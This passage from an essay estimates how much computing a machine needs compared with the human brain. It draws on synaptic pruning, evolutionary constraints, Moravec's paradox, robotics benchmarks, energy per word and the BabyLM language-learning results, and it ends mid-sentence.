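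Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often remove 90% of a trained artificial network's weights with little loss of accuracy. This would reduce the operations tenfold on a machine that skips the removed weights. Regular wiring can sometimes save operations too. In Hamidi and colleagues' largest modules, seven patterns or fewer were enough to reproduce a generated link of 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights with 90% fidelity. Applying seven patterns takes 7 × (80 + 80) = 1,120 multiplications instead of 6,400, a nearly sixfold reduction, though the network might not do its task as well with 10% of the detail missing.

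A smaller share of the cortex's connections could probably be removed. Those artificial networks start with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next, while a cortical neuron connects to only about one in a million of the others and has already lost many synapses during childhood. Nobody has measured how many of the remaining synapses a custom design could do without. A saving by a factor of 1 to 3 seems plausible. A factor near 10 would mean that most of an adult's connections were left over from the generic plan despite years of learning.

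## Growth and inherited design

A brain grows from a single cell and has to control a body long before it is finished, whereas engineers can leave a computer switched off until every part is in place. A newborn breathes and suckles using a brain that will go on changing for decades and can't shut down for repairs. Evolution was similarly restricted, since every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. Either restriction could have left the adult brain with operations that a machine doesn't need.

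Most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, but many of their proteins last only days or weeks, so a synapse has to keep its strength while the cell replaces the molecules that set it. This repair takes energy, but it adds no operations to an estimate based on spikes arriving at synapses, so the estimate can't be lowered for a machine that doesn't need repair.

### Building too many synapses

The genome can't specify each of the brain's connections, and growing neurons make many more synapses than they keep. On the usual account, neural activity helps determine which synapses survive. The loss of the others is called pruning.

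In *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), a pioneering count in people, Peter Huttenlocher examined 21 brains, from newborns to 90-year-olds. He found that synaptic density peaked at one to two years and fell until about 16, but only one of the brains came from someone between 15 and 32. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues filled this gap in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex* (2011) by counting spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. They found that the number of spines in the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning, kept falling until about age 30.

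Synapse density can fall without any synapses disappearing, because a growing brain spreads them through more tissue. But the dendrites that Petanjek and colleagues studied reach their adult length in the third year of life, so the later fall in density means that these neurons lose between half and two thirds of their spines.

Researchers have found pruning in monkeys too. Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023) used an electron microscope to count synapses in the macaque visual cortex (*Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*). *Pyramidal cell development* compares the visual cortex with the prefrontal cortex.

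| What researchers counted | Peak | Adult | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses per cubic millimetre, human frontal cortex | About 1.7 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.5 |
| Spines along dendrites, human prefrontal cortex | In childhood | Reached at about 30 | 2 to 3 |
| Spine synapses per micrometre, macaque visual cortex | 2.44 at 75 days | 0.86 at 3,000 days | 2.8 |
| Spines per 10 micrometres, monkey visual cortex | 30 at 3.5 months | 6 | 5 |
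| Spines per 10 micrometres, monkey prefrontal cortex | 30 at 3.5 months | 25 | 1.2 |

The last two rows use only the densest stretches of dendrite, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. They still suggest that some areas prune far more heavily than others.

Carlsmith's figure of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses is for an adult brain, so his estimate already leaves out the extra synapses that children have. If a child's neurons fire as often as an adult's, two or three times as many spikes may arrive at synapses in parts of the child's cortex. That would not mean the child can do two or three times as much. The extra synapses probably help to build and train the circuit, which works without them once it is finished.

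Engineers do something similar when they train a large network and then remove most of its weights. *Decreasing-Rate Pruning Optimizes the Construction of Efficient and Robust Distributed Networks* reports that neurons in a part of the cortex that serves a single whisker lose synapses at a decreasing rate, and proposes the same schedule for building engineered networks. An adult brain may still have surplus synapses, because pruning stops when their number becomes stable, and nobody knows how close that number is to the minimum.

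### Sensitive periods

Experience affects the brain much more at some ages than at others. If one of a kitten's eyes is kept closed during its first few months, most neurons in its visual cortex stop responding to that eye, and sight in that eye stays poor after it is reopened. Closing an adult cat's eye for the same length of time does little harm. Neuroscientists call such a stage of heightened sensitivity a sensitive or critical period.

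Different brain areas seem to mature at different times. In the human auditory cortex, synapse density peaks about three months after birth and stops falling by age 12. In the prefrontal cortex, it doesn't peak until after 15 months. According to UChicago Medicine's *Connections in brain provide clues to learning*, Huttenlocher linked his synapse counts to the ages at which children best process different kinds of stimuli.

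The sensitive period in the mouse visual cortex runs from about day 14 to day 36. Wildenberg and colleagues found that over those three weeks the density of spine synapses in one layer rose from 0.87 to 1.63 per micrometre. Neurons may well have removed some synapses while adding others, but the total grew, so the data don't fit the idea that sensitive periods are the same as pruning.

Wildenberg and colleagues also argue that genes, more than experience, set the timing of synapse growth and pruning, because mice and macaques add and lose excitatory synapses at similar numbers of days after birth. This evidence is thin because they had three macaques, one for each age, and no measurements between day 75 and day 3,000. The loss in mice appeared at day 523, well past a mouse's youth, so it could be part of ageing.

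A brain may need sensitive periods for stability. Once later areas have learned to use the output of the visual cortex, large changes to the visual cortex would disrupt them. A machine's designers can keep a backup and retrain everything together, but artificial networks can still have sensitive periods. Alessandro Achille and colleagues reported in 2019 that image-recognition networks trained too long on blurred pictures at the start never fully caught up after switching to sharp ones. So a sensitive period can arise from learning itself, without the brain's biological limits.

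### The energy cost of childhood

Growing and running a child's brain takes a large share of the body's energy. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) used brain scans to calculate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At birth, it was equivalent to 52.5% of the body's resting metabolism in males and 59.8% in females. This share peaked in childhood, at 66.3% in males and 65.0% in females. As a share of the child's total daily energy needs, including movement and growth, the peak was over 43%.

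*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the adult brain's share of resting metabolism at 20% to 25%. It also repeats older estimates for children, in which the share fell from 87% in newborns to 44% at age five. Kuzawa and colleagues' figures instead put the greatest demand after infancy, in the years when the prefrontal cortex has the most spines. A five-year-old's brain uses about twice as much glucose as an adult's, according to HealthDay's *When it comes to a growing child the brain comes first*.

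Extra synapses can't account for all of this. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* reports that energy use per synapse in human visual and temporal cortex is two to three times the baseline from age 3.5 until age 12 to 15, an exception to the roughly constant level it otherwise finds. The brain probably also uses some of the glucose as building material instead of fuel.

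Until puberty, children gain weight most slowly when their brains use the most glucose, and growth speeds up as the brain's demand falls. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as support for the idea that human children grow slowly because their brains leave too little energy for growth. The evidence fits this idea well, but both patterns could also result from a schedule that evolved for another reason, such as giving children longer to learn.

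These figures are further evidence that natural selection selected against wasteful brains. A child who could learn as well with half the synapses would have grown faster or survived on less food. But this pressure was strongest while the brain was still learning, so it is better evidence of what training requires than of what running a trained brain requires.

### Whether evolution could resize one part at a time

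The adult brain might still contain surplus operations if evolution couldn't enlarge one region without enlarging others. Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (small insect-eating mammals such as shrews). They found that the size of the whole brain predicts the sizes of its main parts quite accurately, except for the areas for smell. Brain regions also produce their neurons in much the same order across mammals, and the regions that finish late are disproportionately large in big brains.

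Willemet (2020), in *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*, calls this the "late equals large" model. As a simplified example, suppose the cells that produce one brain region double in number 10 times, and those that produce a second double 20 times. If evolution lengthens the whole schedule by a fifth, the first region gets 2 extra doublings and becomes 4 times as large, while the second gets 4 and becomes 16 times as large.

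Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for almost any ability would probably enlarge the whole brain except the parts for smell. If so, human ancestors who needed better memory might also have got more visual cortex than they could use. *Developmental structure in brain evolution* (Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro, 2001) found that for 9 of 11 brain structures, the tendency to vary together mattered more than body size or the mammal group a species belongs to. *Modeling Transformations of Neurodevelopmental Sequences across Mammalian Species* (Workman, Charvet and colleagues, 2013) fitted a single model of brain development to 18 species, from marsupials to humans.

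Even when brain size closely predicts a region's size, the region has more room to change independently than the close fit suggests. Suppose a region's size typically differs from the average by a factor of ten, because some animals are much bigger than others, and typically differs from the predicted size by 40%. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use, brain size would explain about 98% of the variation, yet a visual cortex 40% larger than predicted could matter a great deal to an animal.

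Other researchers favour mosaic evolution, in which selection changes parts of the brain separately. *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* points out that the two camps have drawn opposite conclusions from the same mammalian data. Supporters of the mosaic view emphasise that some regions change together even after accounting for total brain size, and that brain proportions differ between groups of species.

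*Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition* (Farnworth and Montgomery, 2024) describes a group of tropical butterflies with about eight times the usual number of neurons in their mushroom bodies, the insect brain's memory centres. The layout of the circuits has hardly changed. These butterflies rely heavily on memory because they feed on pollen and return to the same places over a long life. In some fish, regions that process electrical signals have grown separately from the rest of the brain.

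In *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration*, Avin, Currie and Montgomery (2021) showed why brain sizes alone can't settle the dispute. They simulated populations of 100 animals for 100 generations, varying how much a mutation that enlarged one brain part also enlarged the others, and how much each part's usefulness depended on the others. Parts tended to grow together if either link was strong. For example, a bigger eye region is of little use without more capacity to process its signals, so selection can keep parts in proportion even when genes could change them separately.

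Genetic studies within species have found that the sizes of different brain parts are substantially independent. Avin and colleagues warn that much of this variation may be slightly harmful and may differ from the mutations that drive evolution over millions of years. The simulation contains no data from real brains, but it suggests that uneven demands on different parts favour mosaic change when something limits total brain size. Energy use plausibly limits the size of human brains in this way.

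Both camps now accept that both kinds of change occur but disagree about which is more common. Many supporters of coupled growth have also come to see it as something selection can favour rather than a fixed constraint. *Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development*, a study of young salamanders, finds support for both models. Coupled growth may have left some surplus tissue in human brains, but the evidence gives no reason to expect much.

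### Changing a design that has to keep working

Evolution can only modify animals that already work, so earlier designs limit later ones, a constraint called path dependence. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this idea to neurons in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Neurons communicate by releasing chemicals that act on other cells' membranes, a method so primitive that bacteria use it too. Moravec thought that natural selection was good at adjusting this method but couldn't replace it, because a replacement would require too many simultaneous changes.

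Animals aren't quite as constrained by inherited design as this suggests. Some neurons pass current directly to each other through channels that join their membranes. These electrical synapses are faster than chemical ones, but brains still rely mostly on chemical synapses, probably because they are more adaptable. Farnworth and Montgomery describe two species of fruit fly with very similar courtship circuits. A chemical signal that excites the circuit in one species inhibits it in the other. Changes to receptors and other molecules at synapses can alter a circuit's behaviour in this way without rewiring it.

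Path dependence is easier to see in the squid, whose ancestors never evolved myelin. Its giant axon is about half a millimetre thick and carries spikes at roughly 25 metres per second. A myelinated fibre about 5 micrometres thick can match that speed with about a ten-thousandth of the cross-section. The squid axon's extra thickness does not change the effect each spike has when it arrives.

The human retina is a more disputed example. Its rods and cones lie behind the nerve cells that process their signals, so light has to pass through those cells first. The axons run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. An octopus has its light-detecting cells at the front and no blind spot. People often cite the vertebrate layout as a mistake that evolution couldn't undo.

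But the inverted layout has advantages. Rods and cones renew about a tenth of their light-sensitive tips every day, and the tissue directly behind them recycles the debris and brings a rich blood supply. In 2007, Kristian Franze and colleagues found that long supporting cells in the retina guide light through the nerve layers like optical fibres. At the point of sharpest vision, most of the nerve cells lie to one side, out of the light's way. The layout also fits a lot of processing inside the eye. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, note that the retina shrinks its output by orders of magnitude before sending it to the brain. The blind spot is a defect, but each eye covers the other's. Turning the retina around wouldn't obviously reduce the number of operations needed to see.

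Evolution can also get around path dependence by duplicating a circuit. The original keeps doing its job while the copy changes. Farnworth and Montgomery give the example of fruit flies in which a duplicated circuit came to respond to a new chemical. Duplication allows larger changes, though it still builds on old parts.

Engineers have much more freedom than evolution. A company can keep selling its old design while it develops a new one that doesn't work yet. In a later essay published by Edge, Moravec wrote that foresight and culture allow bigger and quicker steps than blind evolution. But engineers often build on what they have too. Zador and colleagues complain that nearly all investment in AI goes into one family of networks, the transformers, running on one kind of chip.

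### Training once and running many times

Machines also do not each need to learn from scratch. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, took about 10^19 operations to train, according to Carlsmith, and takes about 10^10 to classify one image. Its owner can make a thousand copies without further training. Training a thousand networks separately would take about 10^22 operations, so copying saves 99.9% of them. But each copy still needs about 10^10 operations per image.

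People can't copy what they know so directly. Dictating a full list of one brain's connections would take about three million years at 40 bits per second, the top of Meister's range for human movements.

Machines can also use one set of weights in many places, as when a single edge detector checks a million positions in an image. This doesn't reduce the operations per image, but if the detector has 100 weights, the network has to store and learn only those 100 numbers instead of 100 million. Each image also provides a million chances to improve them, so the network needs far fewer examples.

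Many copies can also pool what they learn. If a thousand cars each drive for two hours in a day, they collect 2,000 hours of experience, which would take a person who drives an hour a day about five and a half years. A central computer can use all of it to update one set of weights and send the result to every car. This saves time, but the computer still has to process all 2,000 hours, unless it can discard the uneventful ones.

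Copying does reduce the computing power needed to run a machine in one way, because a trained machine can stop learning, while a brain goes on changing its synapses. In ordinary artificial networks, a training step takes about three times as many operations as producing an answer, so a machine that learned from everything it did would need about three times as much computing power as one with fixed weights. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike arrival, partly to cover learning, and a machine with fixed weights could do without that part.

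Zador and colleagues treat fixed weights as a weakness. A doctor keeps learning from patients, but most AI systems stop learning when training ends. A self-driving car that meets an unusual junction learns nothing from it until its makers collect the fleet's data and retrain the model. So a machine with fixed weights needs fewer operations than a brain partly because it does less. Its makers could keep most of that reduction by having it learn only from the few events that matter, but they would need a good way to choose those events.

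Of these freedoms, only replacing the design could greatly reduce the operations a machine needs to match the brain, and only if engineers found better algorithms. Apart from that, we can identify few unnecessary operations that growth and ancestry have left in the brain. If coupled growth had made a third of the brain's operations useless, removing them would reduce the total by a factor of 1.5. A third seems high for an organ that uses so much energy, so the factor is probably closer to 1.

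## Old skills and new ones: movement and perception against abstract reasoning

Animals have been seeing and moving for over 500 million years, while people have done written arithmetic for only a few thousand. If natural selection makes brains efficient by improving them over many generations, the brain should be much more efficient at catching a ball than at long division. A machine could then match the brain with far fewer operations for abstract reasoning, but only slightly fewer for movement.

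### Moravec's argument

Computers could do some things that people find hard, such as proving theorems, long before a robot could walk across a cluttered room. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after Moravec, who described it in *Mind Children*. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled researchers' shock in the early 1970s when they connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

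Moravec attributed the gap to the age of the skills. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for these skills. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are still badly organised. We overlook how good we are at seeing because everyone can do it.

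If this explanation is right, the saving factor in computing power should be close to 1 for vision, because the human method that programmers have to match is nearly ideal. The factor should be much larger for reasoning, because the human method is poor.

A skill's age alone doesn't fully explain how hard it is for machines to match. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that improving at the skill must have greatly helped an animal survive and reproduce. An animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly.

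Erdil also suggests a way to tell which skills selection has optimised most. Among people with equal training, ability should vary much less in a heavily optimised skill than in a new one. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as the average, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others. We tend to call a task easy when everyone does it about equally well, which would explain why the paradox surprises people.

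### A multiplication in the head

Suppose you multiply 47 by 68 in your head, and it takes you ten seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, your brain does the equivalent of 10^16 operations in that time. The method you learned at school needs four products of single digits, shifted into the right columns, and three additions:

56 + 320 + 420 + 2,400 = 3,196.

That is seven operations, so your brain uses about 10^15 times as many as it needs. Most of this activity is unrelated to the multiplication, since you are also seeing, breathing and sitting upright. But even if only a thousandth of it goes toward the multiplication, your brain still uses 10^13 operations to get the answer.

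Moravec's example was pi. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits by hand, finishing in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec judged that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement.

Even a single locust neuron seems able to perform multiplication, so people probably find it hard because they have to hold digits in memory and apply memorised rules to them, using circuits that evolved for other purposes.

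This waste hardly affects how large a computer has to be to match the brain, because the neurons used for multiplication do other work when you aren't calculating. A machine that also has to do that work still needs the operations for it.

### The retina as a measure of an old skill

To estimate the brain's computing power, Moravec looked for a part of it that does something very well and that engineers already knew how to imitate. He chose the retina. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the calculation. About a million fibres leave the eye, and each reports edges or motion in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in similar video, so matching the retina takes

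10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 operations per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up the retina's computing power by volume gives 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. Scaling by the number of neurons, with 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, gives 10^12. In the 1980s Moravec settled on 10^13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Because these estimates differ by up to a factor of 100, the figure for the retina is more reliable than any of the figures he extrapolated from it.

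Even the retina may need more than 10^9. Moravec assumed efficient programs that reproduce what whole groups of neurons do. He grants in *Ripples and Puddles* that imitating every neuron would take more computing, maybe a lot more. Researchers have since trained deep neural networks to predict the responses of individual retinal cells, and Carlsmith notes that estimates based on some of these networks are higher. One such network works in steps of 10 milliseconds, or 100 per second. Repeating Moravec's million detections at that rate, instead of ten times a second, would by itself raise his figure to 10^10. Carlsmith treats these estimates as weak evidence, and a network that predicts a cell's activity may be an inefficient way to do the cell's job.

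Scaling 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain down to the retina's volume gives 10^10 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure. So the robot vision programs needed about a tenth of the operations that the brain's average would suggest, not thousands of times fewer. That fits the prediction that engineers can save little computation on old skills, but the test is weak because either number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

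Object recognition seems to allow a larger reduction in computing power. ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 operations to classify an image, so it could handle ten images a second with 10^11 FLOP/s. If a tenth of the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s goes to vision, the brain uses 10^14 FLOP/s to see, a thousand times as much. But ResNet-152 only picks a label from a list of 1,000, while the visual system also judges depth, follows movement and guides the hands. Machines often do part of an old skill with little computation, and nobody knows how many operations the rest would take.

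### Mathematics and programming

Computers can now do more than the narrow reasoning of the 1960s. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the competition's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main programming contest for universities, where the best student team solved 11. Both results are more than a year old, and newer models are considerably stronger.

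We can work out how many operations the models could use before they needed more than a brain does, though not how many they actually used to get these scores. Olympiad contestants get nine hours, in which a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 3 × 10^19 operations. A language model takes about two operations per parameter (a number it learned in training) to produce a token, which is a word or part of one. With 100 billion parameters in use, it could produce about 160 million tokens for the same number of operations. That is more than 25 million per problem, or the length of over a hundred novels. DeepMind and OpenAI didn't publish their totals, but their models plausibly stayed well below this.

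Olympiad problems are also an easy kind of reasoning for a machine to practise. In Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that programs reason well mainly in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and feedback is immediate. A model can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which ones were good. Mathematics and programming are more like chess, because a computer can check many proofs and run any program. So models may have become good at them because these subjects are easy to practise, rather than because people are bad at them.

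Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill, because it may rely throughout on common sense that animals took hundreds of millions of years to acquire. Moravec agreed that reasoning relies on this older knowledge, but thought the reasoning itself added little difficulty. If Narayanan is right, "new" skills are mostly old skills put to new uses, and the brain may be less wasteful at them than mental arithmetic suggests.

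### Walking, flying and handling objects

Robots have become quite good at getting around. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots could do without human control, found that navigation works commercially, with robots delivering food in several cities, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure. ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, climbed a mountain trail in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the recommended time for hikers. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions in work published in 2023. Its on-board computer could do about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the central estimate for the brain. However, Swift had trained in simulation for one course and could only race.

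Racket sports are harder because the robot has to predict what an opponent will do. In 2024, a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches. It beat every beginner and just over half of the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones. It couldn't serve, so the researchers adapted the rules. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that an ANYmal with a racket could keep up badminton rallies of up to ten shots with a person, using its own cameras to track the shuttlecock.

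Robots' ability to handle objects varies much more. Rivière and Denain collected success rates and speeds for several tasks:

| Task | Success rate | Speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Commercial use, in a space arranged around the robot |
| Sorting packages | 95% | 4 times slower | A one-hour demonstration with a few types of package |
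| Threading shoelaces | 83% | 5 times slower | No test with other shoes |
| A set of difficult tasks, including turning a key | 52% on average | 5 times slower for the key | No test with other locks |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | No robot has done the whole task | Unknown | A person did the screwing |

The figure for warehouses comes from interviews with roboticists, and the one for packages from the robot's maker. Few of the demonstrations tested robots with new objects or in new places, so the figures may overestimate how well the robots would do elsewhere, though robots had folded laundry and tidied in homes they hadn't seen before.

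In 1991, Moravec expected that between 2000 and 2010, robots with computers running a billion operations per second would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Ordinary computers reached that speed on schedule. But in February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad. Either these jobs take far more than a billion operations per second, or the robots lacked something other than computing power.

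The order in which robots have acquired these skills also fits badly with Moravec's explanation. Navigating around obstacles is one of the oldest animal skills, and robots do it well enough to be commercially viable. Skilled fingers are much more recent, and threading a shoelace is more recent still, yet robots do worst at these. Ease of practice again seems a better explanation. A walking robot or a drone can practise in simulation for the equivalent of years, but simulating how fingers touch and bend soft objects is much harder.

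### Other explanations for the gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no similar collection of hand movements existed. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* attributes robots' unreliability in general environments to training datasets that are too small and too uniform. Hao-Shu Fang, who built one collection of robot data, says in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that robotics is at a very early stage compared with language.

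Collections of robot training data are growing quickly. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that the company Generalist AI trained a model on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. By comparison, a 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours. Reading the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its language model Llama 3.1 would take a person roughly 600 million hours, at 200 words a minute and two tokens per word. Scarce data can therefore explain why robots lag behind language models, but not why they lag behind people, who learn from much less.

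Robots have also had less computation for training. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest models for manipulation typically train with about 1% of the operations that leading models in other fields use. One of the largest, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in about 18 years. The same brain would need about 16,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the language model Grok 4. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took only about a tenth as many FLOP as GR00T-N1.5, or about two years' worth. The company's robots have folded laundry in unfamiliar homes, which few two-year-olds can do, so they don't look especially bad at old skills for the computation they have had.

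Weak hardware is another possible cause, since many robot hands have little or no sense of touch. One way to test this is to let a person control the robot. In 2024, people cooked a three-course meal by remotely controlling a Stanford robot called Mobile ALOHA, which no robot could do on its own. Its grippers were good enough for this when a human brain directed them. Better hands would still help, particularly with speed and delicate work.

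The demand for reliability makes robots look worse than chatbots in everyday life. If a household job has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job only 36% of the time. A model that writes a faulty program can often run it, see the error and try again, but a robot that drops a plate can't undo the damage. The demand for reliability explains why a fairly capable robot may not be on sale, but not why robots fail so often in demonstrations.

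The paradox may come partly from which tasks people talk about. Narayanan points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Suppose there were 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard. How hard a task is for people would then not predict how hard it is for computers. But if researchers ignored the 200 tasks on which the two agree, every task that is hard for people would seem easy for computers, and vice versa.

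Narayanan adds that object recognition was a standard example of a skill computers couldn't master until around 2012, when deep networks running on graphics processors suddenly became good at it. This counts against using the paradox to forecast which skills will stay difficult. It is less of a problem for Moravec, who had always said that vision needed far more computing power than researchers had.

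### Ten bits per second

The brain's reasoning can look extremely wasteful because people produce so little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

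Tasks that don't involve typing give similar rates. One champion studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube could have been in any of about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 12 per second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards managed 18 bits per second, and one at memorising 0s and 1s managed 5. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's survey, for reading and recognising objects, are 30 to 50 bits per second.

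The eye takes in far more. Each of its 6 million cones, the cells for daylight vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output at about 10^8 and know of no explanation for it. Meister told Scientific American that the mismatch would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, but nobody knows why they can't.

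The 10-bit rate covers only the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person removes each second, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. When someone is typing, pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. Similarly, the constant small corrections a person makes while crossing an icy car park don't count if the only outcome is reaching the car. The measure therefore leaves out much of what Moravec thought the brain does best. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the figure for conscious tasks but said that including unconscious ones such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025).

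Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner" brain, which uses the few bits needed to control behaviour. They see good reasons for the outer brain to have so many neurons, but none for the inner brain. They also say that a single cortical neuron can transmit 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does. That assumes the neuron fires a few spikes per second at 2 bits each. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, reaching that rate would take about 30 neurons, still a tiny number.

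Producing only a few bits of output can take a lot of computation, as when a chess player spends three minutes choosing among 30 legal moves. A low output rate is therefore not enough to support Moravec's view that the brain is wasteful at new skills. The inner brain also has to store a lifetime of knowledge, most of which has no effect on what a person does in any given second.

### Energy per word

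Now that machines can hold a conversation, one can compare how much people and machines use to produce the same thing. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, made this comparison for the energy used per word. People speak at about 200 words per minute, so a brain that runs on 20 watts uses

20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules per word.

Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy that people and 12 language models use per word. The models, measured on recent NVIDIA processors, used distinctly less than people if each word is assumed to take two tokens.

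This result depends on what one counts. Olin-Ammentorp attributes the brain's entire power use to speech because a person can't switch off seeing or breathing while talking. Counting only the extra 5% or so that the brain uses during a task would give 0.3 joules per word. The comparison also treats all words as equal, but a model may write thousands of hidden words of reasoning before a short answer.

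The models are efficient only when they serve many users at once. A processor has to load the model's parameters from memory for each round of tokens, and it can share that energy among all the users in a batch. With b users, the energy per token is roughly

m + k/b,

where k is the energy for loading and m is the energy each user's token needs separately. If k were 99 times m, a token would take 100 units of energy for a single user but only about 2 in a batch of 100. A brain has no one to share with. Training is extra too, and Olin-Ammentorp calculates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

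To get from energy per word to operations per word, we also need the energy per operation. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, more than most of the 170 AI processors he surveyed. A processor that uses more energy per operation than the brain but less energy per word must need fewer operations per word.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does 3 × 10^14 operations in the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to write a two-token word, about 750 times fewer. If it wrote 100 hidden words for each word of its answer, the difference would shrink to a factor of about 7. Part of the difference comes from work the model doesn't do, since the brain is also seeing, listening and keeping the body upright during those 0.3 seconds.

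How much less computation a machine needs than a brain depends on what the machine is for. One that only writes and calculates can leave out vision and movement, and might need tens or hundreds of times fewer operations. The reduction is much smaller for a machine that must do everything a person can. Even if half of the brain's operations served recent skills such as abstract reasoning, and a machine could do the same work with almost none, the total would fall only by a factor of 2. The brain seems to use many of the same neurons for old and recent skills, so the factor is probably closer to 1.

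## Whether evolution found algorithms that machines cannot easily equal

A language model may use fewer operations than a brain to produce a word, but it needs far more words to learn how. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Llama 3.1 was trained on about 7.5 trillion words, 150,000 times as many. If evolution found a way to learn from so few words, it may have found other methods that engineers can't easily match, and a machine without them might need more computing power than a brain.

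### Language from 100 million words

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that language models are usually trained on three or four orders of magnitude more words than a child hears. In their yearly competition, which began in 2023, teams train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Since 2025 a model may go through its text up to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

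The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model is right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues list, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. An individual adult scores about 90%, and the pooled answers of 20 adults score 96%.

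Models do worse on the constructions that linguists argue about and children seldom hear. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions and did barely better than chance at forming questions. Increasing the training text to 50 million words didn't help with questions.

Progress has also been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry in the 100-million-word category beat the organisers' baselines, which included the previous year's winning design. The best baseline averaged 63.0 on the language tasks and the best entry 58.4. In the 10-million-word category, the best entry beat the baselines by one point. Some models matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but all scored below people on comprehension tasks. Another paper at the same workshop found that models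 trained on 100 million words fall well short of children at understanding what a speaker implies.

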